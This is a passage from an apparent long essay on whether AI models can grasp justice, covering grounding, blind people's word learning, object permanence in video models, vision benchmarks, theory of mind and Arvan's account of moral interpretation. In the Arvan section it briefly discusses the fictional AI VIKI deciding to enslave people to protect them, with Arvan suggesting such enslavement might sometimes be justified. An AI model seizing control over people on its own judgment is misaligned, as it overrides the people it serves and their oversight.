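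So two people would correlate with each other at only about 0.25, and one person would correlate with the group average at roughly √(0.25 × 0.909), or 0.48. That is still higher than the best model's 0.36, even though the models' results were averaged over ten attempts. But the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.36 and 0.91. The stronger evidence that models differ from people is that they all differ in the same direction.

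Chlapanis and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality and social content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate the human ceiling as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models are either close to people or already level with them. On sensory dimensions several models exceeded 0.85, which suggests that newer systems have closed much of the gap that Xu and colleagues found. Models remain weak on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.12.

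The researchers also examined two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then see which words activate a given feature. To find relevant features, the team gave the models sentences that stopped just before a noun and recorded which features were active when the model was about to produce it. For most dimensions, the activity of the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings.

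When the researchers held such a feature at a high value, Gemma 3 4B gave more answers of the corresponding kind. Social answers rose by 14.7%, answers about internal states by 9.4%, and sensory or motor answers by about 5%. The features therefore influence what the model writes. However, some also respond to words outside their category, and artificially raising a feature's value does not show how the model normally uses it.

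If these results hold for "justice", a model can probably say that the word is connected with anger and dealings between people, but will tend to answer an open question about it with related words such as "law" and "equality". Chlapanis and colleagues suspect that further training on text will not change this. But the tendency does not clearly count against understanding, since a judge who thinks first of "law" understands justice no less well than someone who thinks first of being cheated. The experiments measure which associations come most readily, whereas the abilities Hills describes involve explaining an injustice and recognising a similar one.

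### Learning sight words without sight

People blind from birth provide a different test, because they learn words such as "red" and "sparkle" without seeing what they refer to. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) summarises findings that blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgments about how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning, that blind children use "look" and "see" appropriately, and that blind people also use such words figuratively. It also reports that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, and "freedom", which nobody can, so they do not seem simply to treat visual words as abstract ones.

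Visually impaired people also use visual words in everyday language. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (2012) describes a writing competition in Paris where visually impaired adults were asked to describe an experience through senses other than sight. Their texts were still full of visual words. The paper adds that people understand "fairy" and "dragon" without having seen either.

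What blind people know about colour also depends on what language can teach them. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026), they share more of sighted people's understanding of colour for natural things, such as bananas, and for objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than for other manufactured objects. One person can explain to another why a stop sign is red, but no similar explanation would tell anyone the colour of a particular cup.

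Justice is more like the stop sign, because people constantly give one another reasons for calling something just or unjust. The findings therefore favour the view that someone can learn a great deal about justice through language. They also count against a strict requirement that each word rest on direct experience of what it stands for.

But a person born blind, unlike a text-trained model, can hear, touch and move, and she learned "red" from people whose lives she shared. She also has as much experience as anyone of what "justice" concerns, such as promises, shares and unfair treatment. Her knowledge of colour shows only that language can make up for one missing sense when the others are present, which leaves open whether it can make up for all of them. A closer comparison for justice is how people understand wrongs they have never suffered. Most people today understand why slavery is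 unjust from testimony and history, but they have suffered smaller wrongs that may help them understand what they read.

### Adding pictures

Many current models train on images as well as text, which gives a word like "apple" at least some of the connection that Harnad wanted. Xu and colleagues tested whether this made models' ratings more like people's. For each of the 18 dimensions, they measured how closely it was related to sight in people's ratings, and how much better GPT-4, which had trained on images, matched those ratings than GPT-3.5, which had not. The relation to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The newer models also improved on touch and on how easily people can imagine something. But they differed from the older models in other ways too, so the result doesn't show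 that training on images caused the improvement.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested text models from the Qwen3 family and models of the same size that also take images, which allows another comparison. The table gives their average correlations with people.

| Test | Text, 4B | Text and images, 4B | Text, 8B | Text and images, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
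| Properties of 236 abstract words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Ratings on 14 dimensions | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The models trained with images did worse than the text-only models in every comparison. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not show that training with images caused the lower scores. But the text-only 8B model reached 0.81 on the sensory ratings, so a model evidently does not need images in its training to do well on them.

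A picture can show that Ana has much more money than Ben, but not that they had agreed to split it equally or that Ben needs it for medicine. Without such facts, nobody could say whether the division is unjust. If "justice" needs grounding of its own, that grounding is less likely to come from pictures than from taking part in the dealings the word is about, such as making promises, sharing things out, being cheated and having to answer a complaint. Text and photographs can provide knowledge of these dealings and of the people and objects involved, but not the experience of taking part.

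## Object permanence, physical understanding and other minds

To divide a harvest fairly, a person has to know things that are not about fairness, such as that apples still exist when somebody covers them, that a dropped basket may break, and that one person may not know what another knows. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the knowledge that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. It is part of intuitive physics, people's everyday expectations about how objects move, collide, support and contain one another. Infants start to acquire these expectations before they can speak. Several critics of machine learning have argued that a system without them could not understand justice.

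### From dinner to harm

In *Moral Machines*, a 2012 essay in the New Yorker, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that nobody could program Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, because no machine yet grasped the concept of dinner, let alone one as abstract as harm. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis later argued that developers should stop relying on systems that only find statistical patterns, and should build in a grasp of time, space and causality from the start. In the orchard example, a judge may need all three to work out whether the agreement came before the picking, whose crate the apples are in, and whether Ana's carelessness broke the basket.

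Brenden Lake and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in 2017. As Burr and Keeling describe it, machines that learn and think like people would need models of cause and effect, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and the ability to recombine what they know in new tasks. One of Lake's examples is the video game Frostbite. A person who has learned to play it can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to die as quickly as possible, because she knows how the game works. Such changes of goal are very hard for a network that has only learned which moves raise the score. Similarly, someone who understands what goes on in the orchard but has only ever thought about how to divide the money fairly can still say how Ana might cheat Ben without his noticing.

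Burr and Keeling apply the proposal to morality through the concept of blame. People blame somebody only if they think she can act intentionally and foresee consequences, so blame relies on an everyday theory of minds. But Burr and Keeling doubt that moral reasoning always requires a detailed internal theory. An agent could use other people's emotional reactions as a rough guide to what is acceptable, which is much easier than modelling their minds. Such an agent might learn to stop taking Ben's apples because he gets angry, but it would be less prepared for a wrong that nobody had noticed yet.

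In *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene*, a Future of Life Institute podcast recorded in 2019, the interviewer asked Greene, a psychologist, whether a person needs object permanence before she can know what an apple is. Greene answered that you never meet people who understand democratic politics before they understand objects, which he thought obvious but revealing. He also described brain scans of people reading about dogs and cats. The pattern of activity in one small area of the temporal lobe showed which animal was doing the chasing, regardless of whether the sentence was active or passive. Justice depends on roles of this kind, because "Ana cheated Ben" and "Ben cheated Ana" combine the same concepts but call for opposite remedies.

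Marcus's evidence is out of date. Current language models can explain what dinner is, when people eat it, and why it would be rude to invite someone to dinner and serve nothing. But he may still be right that a system that did not grasp dinner could not grasp harm. Assessing that claim requires knowing how an ethical concept is supposed to depend on simpler ones.

### What "prerequisite" could mean

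The claim that justice rests on knowledge of objects and minds can be read in three ways:

- Children acquire this knowledge before they acquire the concept of justice.
- People need this knowledge to apply the concept correctly to actual cases.
- This knowledge is part of the concept, so anyone who lacked it would not have the concept at all.

Greene's remark directly supports only the claim about children. Learning one thing before another does not show that the second depends on the first. Children learn to walk before they learn about elections, but a child who never walks can still learn about elections. Machines may also learn in a different order. Language models could write competent essays about democracy when they did little better than chance at judging whether an object in a video had behaved in a physically impossible way. One could reply that the essays showed no understanding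 of democracy, but that would need a separate argument.

The claim about application is easiest to see in the orchard. Suppose that Ana and Ben go by weight, but 10 of Ben's 20 kg lie under a tarpaulin. A judge who counts only what is visible will divide the 90 euros like this:

Ana: 90 × 40 / 50 = 72 euros

Ben: 90 × 10 / 50 = 18 euros

The right division is 60 and 30, so Ben loses 12 euros. If somebody lifts the tarpaulin, the judge can correct the figures without learning anything new about fairness, because she already had the concept and applied it to the wrong facts. Another judge might see all the fruit and still insist that 72 and 18 is a fair division by weight, so lifting the tarpaulin would not help. Supplying the missing fact and asking again can therefore often show whether someone has misapplied a concept or failed to grasp it.

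The judge may have made her mistake because she never knew about the covered apples, which could happen to anyone. Or she may have watched Ben cover them and then treated them as gone, in which case she lacks object permanence.

Object permanence matters for judging disputes over physical things, but it does not seem to be part of the concept of justice itself. A judge who thought that apples ceased to exist when covered could not distinguish hiding them from destroying them. She would also have a strange idea of ownership, since owning apples includes having a claim to them while one is away. However, people also divide votes, debts and turns to speak, which are not physical objects. Beings that only exchanged messages and had never encountered a physical object could still agree to take turns, and one of them could unjustly break the agreement. They would need to understand that yesterday's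 promise still binds them today, but they could do so without knowing anything about physical objects.

Understanding justice is more likely to require knowledge of other minds than object permanence or physical understanding. Justice is about people's claims on one another, so a being could hardly grasp it without knowing that others have interests, make agreements and act on purpose. Some understanding of agents therefore seems to be part of the concept, but it does not follow that skill at reading faces is.

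### What infants expect

Jean Piaget regarded object permanence as the defining achievement of a child's first stage of development. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), he thought it developed gradually as children acted on things. Later psychologists looked for it in infants too young to search for a hidden toy by measuring how long they looked at an event, assuming that infants look longer at something they did not expect. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then placed a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the hidden box than when the box stopped it.

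Other researchers have used the same method to study fairness. In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) tested how infants react when somebody divides resources between others, and also gave the infants a chance to share. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* summarises the looking-time results, which show that infants between 12 and 15 months look longer when one recipient gets three items and the other gets one than when each gets two.

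Findings about younger infants conflict. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, tested 120 nine-month-olds in three experiments. The infants expected an experimenter to give two puppets one cookie each and noticed when one puppet got both. A 2016 study had found no such expectation at six or nine months, but another study that year found it at ten months. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suggest that younger infants may show the expectation only under very simple conditions.

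Some infants also seem to take work into account. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* reports a study by Sloane and colleagues in which infants of 19 to 21 months found an equal division unexpected when one recipient had worked harder than the other. This resembles the choice between giving two people 60 and 30 euros or giving them 45 each, though the infants only watched.

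These studies measure what infants expect people to do, which may differ from what infants think people should do. The same summary reports that 17-month-olds expect a distributor to favour her own group when there is not enough for everyone. An adult can expect favouritism and still condemn it, and looking times alone do not show whether an infant makes that distinction. Children's own choices also lag behind these expectations. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* notes that school-age children typically prefer equal shares and begin to divide goods by need and merit at the end of primary school. A 19-month-old's surprise at an equal division therefore falls far short of the abilities Hills describes, which include giving the reason for a verdict and applying that reason to a new case.

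A well-known finding about infants' preference for helpers has proved hard to repeat. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who had watched one character help another and a third character get in the way preferred to reach for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with Hamlin's advice. They found that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly as expected by chance, though with so few infants the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. A later study by Lucca and colleagues, which pooled infants from many laboratories, also failed to find the preference. In 2026, however, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported that infants did look more at helpers. It suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that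 its ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill scenario used in most of the failed attempts.

Railton's account of moral learning holds that infants register early who is helpful to others, so it is less well supported if the preference for helpers is weak or absent. The evidence on fairness is better but does not establish a clear order of learning. Most of it comes from infants older than the five-month-olds who watched the drawbridge, which fits Greene's remark. But one study reports sensitivity to unequal division at four months, and neither that study nor Baillargeon's shows when the ability it tested first appears.

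### Hidden objects in video models

Researchers have adapted the infant method to machines. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in masked parts of videos. An encoder turns the video into a more abstract representation, and a predictor fills in the representation of the masked parts rather than their pixels. The researchers showed the network pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, that differed in one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen reappears. They counted the network as right if its prediction error, used as a measure of surprise, was larger for the impossible video.

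V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, where chance is 50%, and for 66% and 62% in two others. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance. The network had no built-in notion of an object, so these results are evidence against Marcus and Davis's view that developers must build in such basic knowledge, at least about objects. But in the tests by type of event, V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through one another.

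Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) then made a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. Each scene has four videos, and an event that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. For example, a ball can roll straight on unless a brick is in its way.

| System | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
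| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B, a video predictor | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 |

Bordes and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each model, so the scores overstate typical performance. V-JEPA's fall from 98.3% to 53.8% suggests that what it had learned about hidden objects in simple scenes did not carry over to complicated ones. The language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

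A prediction error for a whole video also reveals little about what a network retains of a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined this more directly in V-JEPA 2. They made pairs of animated scenes that were identical until a ball passed into a region hidden from the network. In one scene the ball continued to exist there, and in the other it vanished. The predictor produced a representation ẑ of the hidden region, and the researchers compared it with the encoder's representations of the two possibilities, z_present and z_absent:

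e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two representations. If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the scene that still contains the ball. In one of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the average e was +0.014 when the ball had just disappeared from view and −0.030 about a quarter of a second later. The share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the one with the ball fell from 92% to zero. When there had never been a ball, e was lower, at −0.094, so some trace of the ball remained after it disappeared, but too little to keep the prediction closer to the scene with the ball.

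The same network did poorly with stationary objects, like the apples under the tarpaulin, which should be easier to track. When a ball had stopped before it disappeared, the network's prediction was closer to "present" in 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last view of the ball would have achieved about 97%. The network did even worse when a box closed over the ball, with the predictor's output containing the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second later. The encoder's representation still held the information, since a simple classifier could read the box's contents from it with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds.

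The result depends partly on the test. When Xie and Alanwar also masked most of the rest of the scene, as V-JEPA's developers do in training, this size of the network kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds. A little more training also corrected the failure. After 3,000 further steps on animated scenes with containers, the predictor's output favoured "present" in every container scene, up from 5%. The network's score on the older IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without any containers raised it too, so the better score did not show that the network had learned to predict that hidden objects persist.

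Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found another gap between scores and understanding. They measured a network's prediction error at the place and time of the impossible event, as well as over the whole video. One network learned from video recorded by head-mounted cameras worn by infants and young children. Early in training, it judged 66 of 150 pairs correctly by the usual whole-video measure. In 19 of those 66, the error at the place and time of the event was larger for the possible video, and unrelated parts of the picture produced the correct answer. These successes resemble those of Mitchell's image classifier, which sorted files by how long they took to open. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

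### Seeing and counting

People ask language models, not V-JEPA, to settle disputes, and most of the leading language models now accept pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One picture shows a row of coffee mugs, and the question is how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions.

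Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But inconsistency matters especially for justice, which requires treating like cases alike. If a model counts Ben's crates correctly one Saturday and misses one the next, it will pay him differently for the same work, even though it follows the same rule both times.

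Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models had improved significantly on the questions over the previous six months. More difficult tests of vision show larger gaps:

- In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models first tested failed 61.8% of the counting questions on every one of three attempts. A later update added OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of the benchmark's 21 abilities.
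- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85, or 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

These tests mostly concern things that are in view. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks about what a picture or video implies but does not show, such as whether a car would fit between two others, or what a hidden label says when the labels beside it follow a pattern. The benchmark has 522 tasks, and another model grades the answers against criteria that people wrote. GPT-6-Astra scored highest of 25 models, at 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. It scored 60% on tasks about hidden things. Across all the models, the most common cause of failure on those tasks was getting a hidden quantity wrong, as the judge who pays 72 and 18 also does.

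Models do better when they can examine a picture repeatedly with software tools. On a subset of the tasks, these tools raised Claude Fable 5.1's score from 41.2% to 57.7%. Burr and Keeling discuss an older idea from robotics that helps explain such gains. Rodney Brooks argued that a robot often does better to keep checking its surroundings than to build a detailed internal model of them, because the world is its own best model. Similarly, a judge who can lift the tarpaulin needs a less accurate memory of what is under it, though she still has to suspect that something might be there. The tools did not help much with information that a flat picture leaves out. Mistakes about depth, such as assuming that overlapping objects are next to each other, were about as frequent with the tools as without them.

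### Beliefs and intentions

Suppose again that Ana and Ben divide the money by weight of fruit, and that 10 kg of Ben's fruit lies under a tarpaulin. A judge can work out what Ben is owed from the fruit and the money alone. To decide whether Ana deserves blame, the judge also has to find out what she knew and intended.

| What happened | Ana still owes Ben | Is Ana to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| She did not know about the covered fruit and took 72 euros | 12 euros | No |
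| She had seen Ben cover it but did not bother to check | 12 euros | Yes, for carelessness |
| She covered it herself so that nobody would count it | 12 euros | Yes, for cheating |
| She covered it for that reason, but Ben had already weighed it and they divided the money correctly | Nothing | Yes, for trying to cheat |

Judging the first case requires separating what is true from what Ana believes. Greene points out that people can hold an idea in mind without believing it, and that they need this ability to plan and to understand someone who is mistaken. A judge who could not represent a false belief would assume that Ana knew about the fruit because it was there, and would wrongly treat her as a cheat.

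Understanding other minds may in turn depend on moral concepts. Burr and Keeling mention Joshua Knobe's view that moral concepts are central to how people understand intentional action. In Knobe's best-known experiment, a company chairman approves a plan to make money and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the plan harms the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally. When the plan helps the environment, few say he helped it intentionally, although his attitude is the same. If moral judgment affects how people attribute intentions, a system could not finish learning to understand other minds before it learned anything about morality.

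Guo and colleagues tested whether models could infer beliefs, intentions and social roles from pictures and silent videos. In one task, models must work out why a person stops running after a bus. Social understanding was the weakest of four areas for 21 of the 25 models. GPT-6-Astra scored 46.1% in this area, compared with 89.1% for people. It scored 45% on the tasks about beliefs and intentions alone. Models failed those tasks most often because they missed a decisive cue (39% of failures). They misread the intention in 23% of failures and misidentified an object or a person's role in 22%.

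The researchers kept only questions on which reviewers agreed, but they warn that agreement among a narrow group of annotators is no evidence that everyone would read the scene the same way. They therefore treat the scores as a measure of agreement with the annotators, not of what the people in the pictures felt or intended. The tasks also leave out speech, from which people learn a great deal about one another's intentions. The study predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may now be smaller.

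### Do these failures affect moral judgment?

The available evidence fits the view that understanding physical scenes is needed to apply the concept of justice to what one sees, but is not part of the concept itself. If it were part of the concept, a model that lost track of hidden objects should also reason badly about justice in cases described in words. But the language models that Skorski and Landowska tested in 2025 did well at recognising moral values in text, while other models of about that time were close to chance on IntPhys 2. Similarly, Lazar rates the moral reasoning of 2026 systems highly, yet the best model in Guo and colleagues' study scored little more than half as high as people. These comparisons are loose, because the researchers used different models and different cases.

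Guo and colleagues' analysis of 8,573 wrong answers supports the same conclusion. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, 41% to mistaken inferences about what a scene does not show, and only 5% to faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right. If the same holds for moral cases, models that misjudge a filmed dispute will usually have misunderstood what happened.

Understanding justice is compatible with relying on others for the facts. Appeal judges usually decide from a written record, and nobody thinks they fail to understand justice because they never saw the events. They do depend on how well others observed, and they usually accept the trial judge's view of which witnesses were honest, because the trial judge watched the witnesses speak. A model that answers "60 and 30" in a written case also relies on someone else's perception, since somebody noticed the 10 kg of apples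 under the tarpaulin, saw that they mattered and wrote them down. One could object that this makes written cases too easy, but relying on that person doesn't by itself show that the model fails to understand justice.

A more serious objection is that noticing the relevant facts can itself be part of understanding justice. Suppose that a judge can repeat every principle about need but never notices that Ben is ill, worried or short of money unless someone tells her. After enough cases, one would hesitate to say that she understood need and just failed to see it. If models missed signs of need or deceit much more often than equally visible details of other kinds, that would suggest a gap in their moral understanding. Guo and colleagues' results provide only limited evidence on this. Models did worst on social tasks, but they also misjudged the sizes of cars and which way things were facing,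 so much of the problem seems to be with vision in general.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a model the same disputes on film and in writing. In one film, Ben covers some of his crates before Ana weighs the rest. If the model pays 72 and 18 euros after watching the film but 60 and 30 after reading about the same events, the error comes from what it took from the film. If it also pays 72 and 18 after reading that the covered crates belong to Ben, the error comes from how it understands division by weight. A second set of films could vary only what Ana knew, to test whether the model changes its verdict about blame without changing the 12 euros.

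How much these failures matter in practice depends on where a system gets its facts. An adviser that receives a careful written account may never need to recognise a covered crate. Sharkey's example of a robot that looks after children would have to work out for itself who pushed whom, and whether the push was an accident. The 2026 results still support her doubts about such a robot, but no longer support the broader claim that machines cannot follow an argument about what is fair.

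## Episodic memory

A judge who can see every crate in the orchard may still divide the money wrongly, because some of the relevant facts are in the past. Suppose Ana and Ben promised each other last Saturday to take equal shares this week. Today Ana picked 40 kg, Ben picked 20 kg, and the buyer paid 90 euros. Nothing in the orchard shows that they made a promise, so a judge who knows only today's facts will probably divide the money by weight and give Ben 30 euros, 15 less than Ana promised him.

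Much of justice concerns the past. What people deserve depends on what they did, and a precedent is a decision made in an earlier case. Ana owes Ben 6 euros for his broken basket only if she broke it. Need is an exception, since Ben's lack of money for medicine tonight is a fact about the present. A system without a memory for events might therefore seem unable to understand justice.

### Remembering and knowing

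The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which is memory of particular past events, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge. Ben may remember sitting on an upturned crate when Ana offered him half. He also knows that apples bruise, but he probably doesn't remember learning it. According to *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms*, Tulving's definition of episodic memory combines a sense of time, an experiencing self and "autonoetic consciousness", which is roughly awareness of oneself as existing through time. This awareness lets people relive an event as well as know that it happened.

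Brain injuries can affect one kind of memory and spare the other. A Canadian man known as K.C. could no longer recall events from his own life or imagine his future, but he kept his general knowledge.

Judging the orchard case requires knowing about a particular event, but not remembering it in Tulving's sense. Ben's sister, who was not there when Ana made the promise, can judge the division once Ben has told her about the promise. If Ana and Ben both forgot the promise and then found a signed note, Ana would still owe Ben 45 euros.

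Knowledge of objects might be a prerequisite for justice in three ways, and the claim about application fits memory best, because a judge needs information about the past to apply the concept to an actual case. The concept itself seems to require only a general understanding that past events can bind people now.

### Arvan's trilemma

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks memory and imagination have a larger role, because people use them to work out what moral words mean. *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (Arvan, 2018) begins by arguing that a machine given moral terms such as "harm" or "autonomy" will interpret them too strictly, too loosely or unpredictably, depending on the method used.

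Developers could give each term one strict meaning. Arvan imagines programmers who try to be safe by interpreting Kant's principle of respect for humanity as a ban on being the first to use physical force against anyone. Their machine would not be allowed to drag a person off an unsafe bridge. He argues that adding exceptions would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what the exceptions are. In the orchard, a machine that took "equal shares" to mean equal sums in all circumstances would give Ben 45 euros even if he had stayed in bed all day.

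Developers could instead let the machine choose among several meanings, but then it might find one that excuses almost anything. For example, a person who watches an enemy drown can tell himself that he did not kill anyone. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI has to protect people from harm and decides to enslave them, because free people harm one another. Arvan doubts that developers should rule out VIKI's interpretation completely, since temporary enslavement might be justified if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. A machine that can choose among meanings could also interpret "equal shares" as an equal price per kilogram, which would give Ana her 60 euros after all.

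The remaining option is to let the machine learn from what people do. It would then learn their wrongdoing too, and nobody could predict the result. Arvan's example is a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce racist and genocidal messages in less than a day. A machine that learned from pickers who often broke their promises might learn to give little weight to a promise of equal shares.

Arvan applies the trilemma to GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that derives principles from cases that ethicists have judged. GenEth agreed with five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan objects that the questions were easy, and that counting agreements treats every mistake as equally serious. A machine that agreed with people 99% of the time would still be unacceptable if the other 1% included atrocities.

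Arvan then describes a harder case. A car with GenEth brakes in time to avoid a collision, but a distracted driver behind is about to hit it and cause a ten-car pile-up that could kill six people. The car could prevent this by swerving into the next lane, where it would kill three children whose family are friends of the people in the car. Arvan thinks GenEth would almost certainly swerve, because its principle doesn't include friendship or the other driver's negligence. If GenEth could reinterpret its terms, it might decide that distracted drivers have given up their right to safety and start aiming at them.

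### Six steps

According to Arvan, people escape the trilemma through mental time travel. They simulate possible pasts and futures and imagine what it would be like to experience them. Someone tempted to steal from a shop may imagine the manager turning round, or how guilty she would feel next week. Even if these outcomes are unlikely, she would regret them, and she cannot know which future she will have. Arvan calls this the problem of possible future selves.

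Arvan argues that the only rational course is to act in a way that all of a person's future selves could endorse. Since some of those selves may care about other people, the person has to consider other people's interests too. Arvan derives four principles from this: minimise coercion, help one another, negotiate fair compromises when these aims conflict with each other or other values, and develop a settled disposition to do all of this. A fair compromise requires roughly equal bargaining power.

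People who follow these principles settle the meaning of moral terms together. Suppose Ana spent 10 euros on fuel to take the apples to the buyer. "Equal shares" could mean 45 euros each, or it could mean that Ana first takes back her 10 euros and they split the other 80, which gives her 50 and Ben 40. Arvan's six steps would then go like this:

1. Ana estimates which people around her are generally motivated by the four principles.
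2. She regards these people as the moral community. Someone who wants to pay foreigners less does not get a say on that subject.
3. She works out which interpretations the community accepts, correcting for unfair differences in bargaining power. The other pickers might accept either treatment of the fuel, but not an equal price per kilogram.
4. She chooses the interpretation within or near this range that seems best in the situation, and deducts the fuel.
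5. She responds to feedback. If Ben complains that nobody mentioned fuel and the other pickers agree with him, she reconsiders.
6. Her final decision becomes one more example of how people use the term, and slightly changes what the community accepts.

Arvan recommends building machines that do the same. Their interpretations could vary but would stay close to the moral community's, and they would learn from people who care about fairness instead of from everyone. Built this way, VIKI would have noticed that her plan horrified people and would have dropped it.

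Arvan even expects such machines to do better than people, who often fail to imagine how others see things. He points out that chess programs already simulate possible outcomes more reliably than people do. But a chess program has the exact rules of the game, and nobody has comparable rules for how Ben will react to a deduction for fuel. A machine with a mistaken picture of Ben could be wrong in every conversation it simulates with him, however many it runs.

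### Is simulation necessary?

Some of Arvan's evidence comes from comparing groups. Animals, psychopaths and adolescents all seem to have weaker mental time travel than typical adults, and people hold them less responsible or not responsible at all. But these groups also differ from typical adults in other ways. Animals have no language, for instance, and psychopaths lack concern for others.

The experiments he cites are better evidence. Prompting people to think about their futures made them save more money and made them less inclined to lie, cheat or sell stolen goods. Inhibiting mental time travel with magnetic brain stimulation had the opposite effect on both prudent and moral decisions. These results suggest that simulation helps people behave well, but they do not show that people need it to know what "harm" or "equal shares" means, which is what the trilemma is about.

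Most of Arvan's account concerns imagined futures, but memories may matter more. *Morality across time* reports several studies in which people's memories of their own lives supported moral representations more reliably than the futures they imagined.

Arvan admits that he cannot rule out a machine that follows the six steps without mental time travel. He doubts that one is possible, because the steps require concern for how other people might react, and he thinks a substitute might have to perform the same computations. This reply makes his claim easier to defend but much weaker, because any system that predicted people's reactions and gave them weight would then qualify, even if it could not relive anything. A language model can already predict that Ben will object to 60 and 30, and whether it gives his objection any weight depends on its motivation rather than its memory.

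It is also unclear how much Arvan's own account depends on simulation. A machine would still have to interpret the words "coercion" and "fair" in the four principles. He answers that a machine with human capacities would interpret them as people do when they reason properly, but this assumes that his design succeeds. He also says that people of conscience regard radical departures from the community's interpretations as too risky. The first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it took this risk. Arvan can reply that defenders of slavery do not belong to the moral community, but then the principle against coercion excludes their view, not the ability to imagine the future.

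Language models are a further reason to doubt that simulation has to be built in. Their developers trained them on text and then on rated answers, without programming any mental time travel, yet the models usually interpret a phrase like "equal shares" much as the pickers would. The ratings resemble the feedback in step 5, although the developers choose the raters. Arvan was right that the results of such training are hard to predict, and developers still discover unwanted behaviour only when they test a model or after they release it. But his argument shows at most that simulating the past and future is one good way to interpret moral terms.

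### Moral judgment in people with amnesia

If understanding justice required mental time travel, people who lost that ability should also lose some of their understanding. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is important for remembering events and imagining scenes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, compared five men in whom brain inflammation had damaged the hippocampus on both sides with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. When describing events from their lives, the patients gave an average of 33 episodic details, while a separate healthy group gave 51. The patients and this second group gave about the same number of general facts.

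Each man read 50 short scenarios and said whether he would take the action described. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as choosing a path for a turnip harvester. Others were moral but impersonal, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet. In the personal scenarios with little conflict, the action was plainly terrible, such as leaving an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather seats. Most of the high-conflict scenarios asked whether the participant would kill one person to save several. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting a dying sailor, because there isn't enough oxygen for everyone.

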